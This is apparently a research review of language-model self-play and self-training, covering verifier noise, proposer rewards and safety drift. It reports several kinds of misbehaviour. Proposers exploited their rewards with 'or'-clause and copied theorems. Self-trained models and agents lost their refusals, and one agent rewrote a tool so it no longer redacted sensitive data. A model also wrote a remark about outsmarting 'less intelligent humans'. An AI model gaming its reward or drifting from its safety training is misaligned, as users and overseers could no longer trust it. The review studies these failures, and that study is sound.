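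The researchers supplied one example exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged. Starting from that example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model raised its average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6, and on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained 3.2 points but also wrote some alarming remarks in its reasoning.

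People wrote these benchmarks and their answers, so the gains don't depend on the loop's own scoring. It is less clear how much new ability the gains represent. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached an overall average of 46.8, while the instruction-tuned version of that model scores 46.7. Matching that score without the instruction-tuning data is impressive, but the base model may already have had much of the ability.

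### Seven runs with and without a gate

Absolute Zero uses Python both to decide which exercises enter training and to mark the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied these two uses separately. They call the filter on exercises a data gate, and they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on deduction tasks with different combinations of gate and rewards:

- With the gate on, an exercise enters training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in the right format gets in.
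- A grounded solver earns reward for matching Python's output. An intrinsic solver earns the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer, so an answer that 12 attempts agree on earns 0.75.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. A grounded proposer's reward measures success against Python's output, and an intrinsic proposer's reward measures it against the output that the proposer itself claimed.

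They repeated the runs in a tiny language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, and the language was new to the model.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
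| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run with the gate learned, including the two in which the solver's reward never involved a true answer. The Python runs without it all ended far below where they started. Tests of input prediction and code generation showed the same difference.

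The runs collapsed in two ways. With an intrinsic solver, the solver's attempts converged on answers unrelated to the programs. In the Python runs, the solver was earning almost the maximum reward within about 200 steps, though almost none of its answers were correct. This is the collapse that majority voting produces, and it happened in both languages.

With a grounded solver, the exercises caused the problem. Some Python programs can give a different output each time they run. For example, a program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order. The answer key records the order from one run, which the solver can't predict by reasoning. Without the gate, the training data filled up with such programs and the reward became uninformative. The tiny language can't express these programs, and grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy in that language.

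Pu and colleagues' reward formula favored unpredictable programs. It gives the proposer the full reward of 1 for an exercise that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero would give 0. Part of the collapse may come from this choice of reward.

### A grounded proposer that made things worse

With the gate off and an intrinsic solver, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer whose reward depends on Python's output writes clean, well-structured programs, and that a solver's attempts agree most easily on such exercises. The solver's reward measures only agreement, so these exercises make its attempts converge on wrong answers faster.

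An accurate signal for one role could plausibly speed up the failure of another, but the evidence here is thin. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the two Python runs ended in the same place. In the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the one with the intrinsic proposer at 0.18, so the grounded proposer did less damage there. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous exercises.

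### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that randomly let some failing programs through, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. The leak rate is the share of failing programs that the gate lets through, not the share of bad exercises in the training data.

With no leak, the solver's reward late in training exceeded its true accuracy on the training exercises by 0.16. With a 5% leak, this gap was 0.44, but accuracy on separate test exercises of the same kind was 0.668, close to the 0.674 with no leak. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak.

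At a 40% leak, the model's average score over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its 0.313 before training. A developer who checked only that this average had not fallen would have missed a total collapse on the task the model was training on. With a strict gate, the average reached 0.619, so a comparison with a healthy run would have revealed the problem.

The exact thresholds are less reliable than the overall pattern. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 500, test accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. But a 5% leak from the start had left accuracy at 0.668. Either a late leak does more harm than an early one, which would be odd, or results vary a good deal between runs. Random variation of that size couldn't easily explain a fall to 0.004, though.

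A strict gate can also leave the model with too few new exercises. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises entered the training data. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old exercises, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues think this was mainly because too few exercises were at the right difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

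### Is the gate more important than the reward?

In Pu and colleagues' Python results, changing the rewards made little difference once the gate was fixed. Their conclusion that stability depends on the gate and not on the reward fits these results, but it is too strong as a general claim.

The gate is an outside check because it runs every program and confirms that there is a definite answer, which the model could not establish from its own judgments. In the run with intrinsic rewards and a gate, Python therefore checks the questions and the model marks the answers. That run worked, which suggests that an outside check on one part of a loop can sometimes make up for the lack of one in another. It doesn't show that a loop can work without any outside check.

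Removing the gate also made the "grounded" reward less grounded. Python's check of an answer is a grounded reward when the program has one fixed output, but a proposer that can write programs with random outputs can make the check meaningless. In the tiny language, the proposer couldn't write such programs, and the solver's reward did matter. Without a gate, grounded solvers scored 0.50 and 0.58, while intrinsic solvers scored 0.38 and 0.18. The test had only 150 problems, so 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the 0.60 that one gated run scored.

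A strict gate is not always enough to prevent collapse, either. The mathematics problems in DAPO have definite answers and would pass any reasonable gate, yet majority-vote training on them still collapsed, sometimes within a few hundred steps. Something else must have helped keep the gated runs stable for up to 700 steps. It may have been the small supply of new exercises, since collapse is less likely with small sets of problems.

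### How many mistakes can a verifier make?

A gate and an answer key still leave the question of what happens if the checker sometimes marks answers wrongly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this for a fixed set of tasks. Write TPR for the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and FPR for its false-positive rate. The difference between them,

J = TPR − FPR,

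is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that might as well toss a coin.

The training method they studied compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then in the simplest case it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

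where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear, however noisy the verifier is. If J is below 0, they take over. Noise changes how fast this happens but not where it ends, hence the paper's title.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and falsified some of the test results. Each figure is an average over five runs, and accuracy before training was 12.8%.

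| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up is still a prediction, because training stopped after two passes over the data, when the noisy runs were well behind.

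Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even more tolerance in a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems. They picked a random share of problems and reversed every test result for each problem's group of answers. The final score stayed within one point of clean training when the share was up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though the uncertainty allows somewhat larger losses. Reversing a group's results reverses its update, so reversing a share q of groups leaves, on average, 1 − 2q of the original signal. At 30%, 40% of the signal remains, still in the right direction.

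Both experiments drew the errors at random, but real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 15% of the time, and the verifier always accepts both and rejects everything else. It accepts 15 of every 90 wrong answers, so J is high, at 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. But the two accepted answers earn the same reward, and in Rad and colleagues' model, training then concentrates on whichever was more common at the start, so the model ends up giving the wrong answer every time. As this happens, J falls to 0, because the verifier accepts all the wrong answers that remain.

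Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random errors don't represent persistent blind spots. They came closer to simulating blind spots when they replaced the tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

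Pu and colleagues argue that self-play tolerates less noise than this theory allows. A gate with a 40% leak accepts every good exercise and 40% of the failing ones, which gives J = 0.6, yet their model collapsed. They suggest that bad exercises lead the proposer to write more bad ones. That may well happen, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because their J describes how well the gate sorts exercises, while Rad and colleagues' J describes how well the reward sorts answers. The solver in the leak experiment was rewarded for agreeing with itself, so the theory made no prediction about that run.

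### Correct, but not what anyone wanted

Even a verifier that never errs can't confirm that a formal statement matches what people meant. *Sage* (2026) points out that a formal version of a theorem can omit a crucial assumption, or make the claim trivial, and still pass Lean's checks on its form.

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get this translation wrong, using material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system for theorems, exercises and examples produced Lean code that compiled for 19.0% of them, and only 48.4% of that code meant the same as the original. The system with the highest compile rate (27.3%) had the lowest rate of faithful translation (8.4%). These were fairly small open models, so the strongest current ones probably do better. The measurements are also rough, because another language model judged faithfulness, and it agreed with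 human labels on only 75% of statements in a separate test.

Checking the meaning by hand is slow. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built a test set of 460 items that matches each phrase of the original with its formal counterpart, which took 4,982 links, or about 11 per item. Automatic checks can help. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes one that translates legal rules into logic and back into English and tests for formal equivalence. Rules that failed the test had drifted from their original meaning about twice as often as rules that passed, so passing makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

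A self-play loop can contain the same gap. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write planning problems, each with a story, a mathematical version and code. Gurobi, a program that finds optimal solutions, solved the mathematical version. The model was then given only the story and had to recover the same optimal value. Training this way raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average across six benchmarks from 56.2% to 81.6%. But Gurobi received only the mathematical version, so it couldn't check whether that version matched the story. If the story leaves out a number, the model will usually fail to recover the value, and the system discards problems that no attempt solves. But if the model misreads the story in the same way when writing the problem and when solving it, the values match and the mistake goes into training.

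A wrong program can also return the right value. One of the benchmark problems asks for the cheapest set of foods that provides enough protein, carbohydrate and calories. The answer is $32, for 16 portions of the cheapest food, which supply more than twice the protein and carbohydrate required. A program that ignored protein and carbohydrate would also return $32 and count as correct. Ordinary software tests have the same weakness. Plesner and colleagues use problems with three tests each, and they note that passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove a program correct for every input. It is hard to say how often wrong programs pass, because counting them requires a better test.

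A result can be correct and faithfully stated but not worth having, such as a slight variation on a known theorem. The closest thing to a measurement of this gap between correctness and value is evidence on whether valid exercises make good practice. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded their proposer only for producing correct problems, the final average was 76.7%, about five points lower than with a reward that also favoured more intricate ones. In *Absolute Zero*, training on deduction tasks alone gave an overall average of 43.3, compared with 46.8 for all three kinds of task, although Python checked every exercise in both cases.

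Rewarding intricacy introduces another proxy. Jiang and colleagues present a problem from their last round of training as an example of how sophisticated the proposer had become. The task is to divide a hackathon's projects among nine categories at the lowest cost, subject to ten constraints. Three of the constraints require at least one project from each of three groups of categories. Choosing one project from the cheapest category in each group solves the problem, and the other seven constraints don't affect the answer.

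## What goes wrong when the system sets its own problems?

Even a perfect verifier doesn't determine which problems the solver should practise on. A solver quickly stops learning from problems it can already solve, such as proving that 2 + 2 = 4, so a fixed source of problems soon stops being useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) froze the proposer, the model that writes practice theorems. The solver mastered the kinds of theorems the frozen model produced and had less and less to learn from them. The proposer therefore has to keep changing, and it needs its own reward to guide those changes.

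### Paying for difficulty

Most proposer rewards, like Absolute Zero's 1 − s, depend on the solver's success rate, s. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as setting tasks that "maximize learnability", but the formula contains only the success rate. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. If k of n attempts succeed, the proposer receives a reward of (n − k)/(n − 1), so with five attempts, the reward is 1 for one success and 0.25 for four.

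R-Zero instead favours problems that the solver gets right half the time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start a Challenger and a Solver as separate copies of one model, and pay the Challenger

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that count as successes.

| Successes in ten attempts | One minus the solve rate | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
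| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for setting problems of medium difficulty is that a solver learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, and the contrast is greatest when half of them succeed. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the solver's KL divergence from the best policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solver's success rate. This lower bound is largest at p = ½.

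R-Zero has no answer key, however, so it counts an answer as a success if it matches the Solver's own most common answer. If the Challenger writes a question with two possible readings, and the Solver picks each reading half the time, the question earns the full reward. The ambiguous question plays the same role as the static in the noisy TV problem.

### Hard, solvable and useless

Difficulty can be a poor guide even when every answer is checked. Suppose a solver needs a lemma to prove a target theorem and can prove the lemma in half its attempts. Under the 1 − s rule, the proposer earns 0.5 for setting the lemma.

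Suppose the proposer writes "A or B or C or D or E", where A is easy to prove and the other four statements are false. A proof of any clause proves the whole statement. If the solver picks a clause at random and always proves A when it picks A, it succeeds 20% of the time and the proposer gets a reward of 0.8. Adding three more false clauses raises the reward to 0.875. R-Zero's rule would give the full reward of 1 for "A or B". All of these problems are hard and solvable, but the solver learns little from them except how to spot the easy clause.

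*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects to R-Zero's reward on similar grounds. It argues that the reward measures only how confused the solver is, and that solving a confusing problem may not build the skill people want.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a judge of the problems. They began with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, mostly machine-translated from existing problem collections, and set out to prove as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, served as Solver, Conjecturer and Guide.

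In each round, the Conjecturer saw every target that the Solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related theorem for it. The Solver made eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checked the proofs. The Solver then trained on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half. The Conjecturer trained on the product

reward = difficulty × quality.

Difficulty was 1 − s, or zero for theorems that the Solver never proved and for the easiest 30% of each batch. The Guide supplied the quality score:

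quality = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. The total is set to zero if it is negative or if the complexity is 3 or 4. A lemma with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy therefore scores 6. If the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the Conjecturer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A long string of "or" clauses with the same solve rate earns nothing, because its difficulty score is multiplied by a quality score of zero.

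The researchers ran the self-play system for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments like it, and fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off. Its estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best version of plain reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The self-play system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved.

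The 7-billion-parameter system also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four attempts at each ("pass@4"). But the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds and trained between them. The count also covers only the problems it was training on, so it doesn't show that the small model would do better on new theorems. Still, Lean checked every proof, so the proofs are valid regardless of how many attempts they took.

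### How much did the Guide help?

Without the quality score, the Conjecturer behaved roughly as in the example above. Over 80% of its theorems ended up with "or" in their conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver had far more solvable problems to train on but proved fewer targets.

Removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling only slightly, from 67.1% to 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this gap was 1.6. Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning remained despite the collapse. When the researchers removed the Guide and also stopped showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets, the system wrote plenty of difficult theorems but did no better than plain reinforcement learning. The list of targets, which came from outside the loop, seems to have mattered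 more than the system's judgement of its own problems.

The Guide's judgement also depended partly on people. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated problems, looked for flaws and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions mention "or" clauses and tell the Guide to score the worst cases zero. The absence of those clauses from the main run is therefore weak evidence that a model would have recognised the problem unaided. The Guide originally produced usable output only about half the time, so the researchers also trained it on 2,048 examples of well-formatted scoring from GPT-4.1 mini.

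After that, the Guide stayed frozen. No one corrected the main run, but people had already corrected the reward between runs, as Schaul expected would happen in practice. If the Conjecturer had found a new kind of useless problem that the instructions didn't cover, nothing in the loop would have added a rule against it. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the Solver improves.

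A proposer can also fail because of the solver. With a different training method, the Solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets zero reward in both cases, which left it almost nothing to learn from, and the system did no better than the same method without self-play.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

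*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces difficulty with an estimate of what the solver would learn. Training on a task moves the solver's weights in some direction, given by the gradient g of its error on a correct solution. A set of reference problems, which stands for the skills people want, has a gradient g_ref of its own. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by about η(g · g_ref). The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

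r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Suppose g_ref is (1, 0), and three tasks with the same solve rate have gradients (3, 4), (0, 5) and (−3, 4). Their rewards are 0.6, 0 and −0.6. Training on the third task would make the solver worse at the reference problems, but a reward based on difficulty would be the same for all three.

The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's coding setup, using 32 mathematics problems with known solutions as the reference. The proposer never saw them.

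| Proposer reward | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient direction | 58.4 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty was no better than giving it no reward, though the "none" row comes from a single run. The gradient reward did best, but the averages alone make its advantage look more certain than it is. Its three runs varied a good deal in mathematics, and computing the gradients made training take about a third more computing time. With roughly equal computing time, its lead over the difficulty reward shrinks to about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The 32 solved problems are also an outside signal, and a closed loop would have to use a set fixed at the start.

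The Lean version used no outside solutions. It showed the proposer a "seed" theorem that the solver had already proved, and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. A copy of the seed has the same proof, so it has the same gradient and a cosine close to 1, and the proposer learned to copy. After 39 rounds, 77.5% of its eligible theorems were the seed with different names. By round 75, about 96% were near-copies by a looser measure based on shared words and symbols.

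To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words and symbols that the new theorem has in common with the seed. Copying almost vanished. After 150 rounds, the system had proved 2,031 of the same 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 under a difficulty reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. The saving is useful, but a lead of 21 theorems from one run of each method is small.

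The copying version still proved slightly more targets, on average, than the version with the difficulty reward. As with the strings of "or" clauses, the proposer thoroughly exploited its reward, but this did surprisingly little harm, probably because Lean checked every proof and the solver kept attempting the real targets. Bad practice problems wasted the solver's time, but they could not train it on wrong proofs marked as correct.

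### When the answer key gets worse

R-Zero has no such protection, because the Solver's majority answers become its training labels. Heakl, Choi and colleagues cite figures showing that the accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63% (*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, 2026). These match the figures in the original paper, for which Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions in each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They later repeated the check with larger samples and Gemini in place of GPT-4o.

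| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | Not measured | 42% | 46.5 |

The two referees' estimates differ by up to 14 points, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steady decline. The reward contributes to this decline because it is highest for questions on which only half the Solver's answers agree, and narrow majorities are the least reliable. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find harder questions to keep agreement at one half. Solver accuracy reflects this shift, with the Solver from round 1 answering 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the questions from round 3.

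The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged about 42.6 before training, so R-Zero did improve it, and it kept improving while the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the eventual decline, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Label errors may harm smaller models more, so this comparison doesn't rule them out as the main cause. But He and colleagues found that a model can improve for a while on majority labels that are all wrong, which also suggests that label accuracy only partly determines whether a model improves.

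Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of variety as well. They penalise questions that share too many words with others in the batch, and performance drops without the penalty. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, since a proposer can repeat a problem with new names and numbers. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". *OpenSIR* (2025) reports that a proposer without a reward for diversity writes repetitive problems of little value, and that adding the reward nearly doubled the range of concepts covered.

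R-Zero performed worse when the roles shared one set of weights. Label accuracy fell from 63% to 33% in three rounds, and the Solver's performance peaked after the first round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Training the Challenger may not be necessary. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, kept the question writer frozen, had it rewrite its questions repeatedly, and tended to keep the versions that the solver found harder. The results were competitive with R-Zero's in less than half the time. This is compatible with Bailey and colleagues' result, in which a frozen Conjecturer failed to keep up, because here the solver's current ability still determined which questions were kept. The labels still came from majority votes, and the method's theory guarantees only sharpening towards the solver's first majority answers.

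Heakl and colleagues replace majority-vote labels with answers computed by a fixed program. Their system has the model turn each image into a structured record, such as a list of objects and their positions, and the program then writes a question and computes its answer from the record. Human raters judged 94% of these answers correct, whereas they found 24% of majority-vote labels wrong for questions about images. However, people have to write the question templates, and the solver practises only the kinds of question that the templates can express.

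### Why the gains level off

Dr. Zero suggests that access to outside information doesn't by itself keep a loop improving. Its proposer and solver could both search Wikipedia, and no one supplied training questions. These are the average shares of test questions answered correctly after each round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.326 |
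| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

The smaller model ended level with Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human questions and answers, which scored 0.327. But most of the improvement came within about 50 training steps, and Yue and colleagues report that rounds beyond the third added little or nothing. Some of the problems were technical, including inconsistencies in how the system encoded text across several searches. Another problem was that the solver earned reward for matching the proposer's own answers. The proposer was told to base these on the passages it had found, but Yue and colleagues accept that some were still wrong or ambiguous.

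Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for such plateaus in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn. In slides for the paper, they call proposer–solver training "not real self-play" because it isn't a zero-sum game and has no equilibrium to converge to. It is closer to an automatic curriculum, so the minimax guarantee doesn't apply and something else has to ensure progress.

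One measure of learnable information splits the shortest description of a dataset into two parts: the length of the best model of the data that a learner of limited size could use, and the number of bits that remain unpredictable with that model. Only the first part counts as learnable. As with Schmidhuber's compression progress, blank pages and pure noise are both worthless, and good practice problems need structure that the solver has not yet learned but can learn.

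To estimate this, they train a model on the data and measure its loss on each token, in bits, when the token first appears in training and again after training. They subtract the second loss from the first and add up the differences across all tokens. A token whose loss falls from 5 bits to 2 adds 3 to the total, and one whose loss stays at 5 adds nothing.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. Problems that asked for a program contained much more learnable information than those that asked for an input or an output, a difference that solve rates alone would not reveal. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of growing. They recommend improving the proposer and the verifier along with the solver, enlarging the model as it learns, and having the proposer seek out new material that suits the solver's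 current level. Seeking out new material in this way goes further than Dr. Zero's fixed access to a search engine.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments are small, and none of them tests whether a loop with steadily rising learnable information would keep improving. Liu and colleagues concede that not all learnable information is useful for the task. A proposer that maximised learnable information could fill the curriculum with varied, learnable problems in a subject that nobody wanted the model to study.

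## What happens to safety and values during self-training?

People want a language model to solve problems, but also to refuse dangerous requests, protect private information and tell the truth. Developers usually train for the last three before self-play starts. Self-play on coding exercises doesn't reward them, so the model might keep them because the training doesn't affect them, or gradually lose them because nothing reinforces them.

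*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to predict which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behaviour is at the start and how much more reward than average it earns. By that logic, the reward has no direct effect on a behaviour that never comes up in training. But all of a model's behaviours share the same weights, so an update that improves its coding can also change how it responds to a request for a bomb recipe.

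### Self-trained models that became less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of several models before and after self-training. They call self-improvement that has unintended harmful effects "misevolution". The models included four from Absolute Zero, the system that writes its own coding exercises and checks them with Python. They also tested AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks in machine-generated environments.

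All five models became less safe after self-training. The 7-billion-parameter general-purpose Absolute Zero model then gave safe responses 59.5% of the time. Extra safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety fell gradually throughout.

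The self-made exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful, but Qi and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. One plausible reason is that the model practises complying thousands of times and never gets a request it should refuse. Every coding exercise deserves an attempt, and in Absolute Zero a refusal would count as a badly formatted answer and lose the model a point.

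Each model was compared only with its earlier version, so these comparisons don't show that self-made tasks are worse for safety than the same amount of practice on human-written ones. Some of the Absolute Zero models also began as base models, which have little safety training to lose. Part of the change may be that they became better at following instructions of any kind, including harmful ones.

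SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that target its recent failures, and it gives clearer evidence of a loss of safety. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

### Losing safety without changing the weights

An agent can also change itself by rewriting its notes, instructions or tools. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from its past attempts at software problems. After three rounds, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

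A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and the customer gave it a high rating, which served as a proxy for good service. From this one misleading example, it learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tries to trace such failures to the agent's own changes. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. It first does a series of ordinary tasks and receives feedback on how well it completes them, but not on safety. In response, it can rewrite its standing instructions, its tools or how it handles memory. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it new tasks, all of which it can complete safely. They give the same tasks to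 a second agent that has never changed itself.

One agent rewrote a tool so that it removed sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default. The change may be convenient when the user wants a complete record, but it is dangerous when the agent later uses the tool to write to an employer.

| Tests | Unsafe, self-changing agent | Unsafe, unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| 720 final tests | 43.9% | 0% |
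| All 3,435 candidate tests | 32.2% | 24.3% |

The zero in the first row is misleading on its own because of how the tests were chosen. An automated search started with tests that the unchanged agent had passed safely, then revised them to find cases in which only the self-changing agent failed. The gap shrinks to eight points in the second row, which includes the tests that the search discarded. Even that gap doesn't estimate the difference in everyday use, because the search targeted failures throughout. Self-change did raise the share of final test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

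A language-model judge classified each failure by whether it could be traced to an earlier self-change. The comparison between agents supports a link between failures and self-change as a whole, but not any particular note or tool. Das and colleagues acknowledge that linking failures to a particular item would require comparing two agents that differ only in that item.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps catch some of these failures. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the agent had changed its tools, catching only 54.8% of the harmful outputs in those cases, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

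### One alarming remark and sixty training runs

Absolute Zero also produced what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". While planning a coding exercise, their Llama-3.1-8B model wrote that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans."

Part of this remark describes the proposer's task, which was more or less to outsmart a machine, since it earned reward for exercises that the solver often got wrong. Nothing in the task called for the insult to humans, but pretraining text contains plenty of similar boasts. Zhao and colleagues say that such reasoning appeared occasionally. Showing that self-play made it more common would require counting such remarks before and after training, using the same prompts. The example does show that a reward based only on whether code runs and answers match won't discourage a remark like this.

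In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, in 60 separate runs on questions that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. In half the runs, the model was told that it could use the reward to shape itself, and in the other half it was only asked for a grade.

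The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some expressed loyalty to the Party, some wrote hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to say that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10".

The original model always denied being conscious or having feelings, but many of the trained models claimed one or the other. These claims are weak evidence of what the models believed, because many had also started answering yes to any question. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, but it still shows the risk of generalising from one run. A developer who saw only a model that had become a Party loyalist might conclude that self-reward makes models patriotic.

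### The case that lasting safety is impossible

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents can't keep evolving on its own, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at the same time.

Their argument describes safety as a probability distribution over outputs, π*, which gives each output the probability it would have under people's safety standards. Write Θₜ for the state of all the agents after t rounds, and Pₜ for the distribution of outputs they train on next. The system's distance from safety is KL(π*‖Pₜ). The argument then goes as follows:

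1. In an isolated system, the next state depends only on the current state and chance. No new information about π* comes in.
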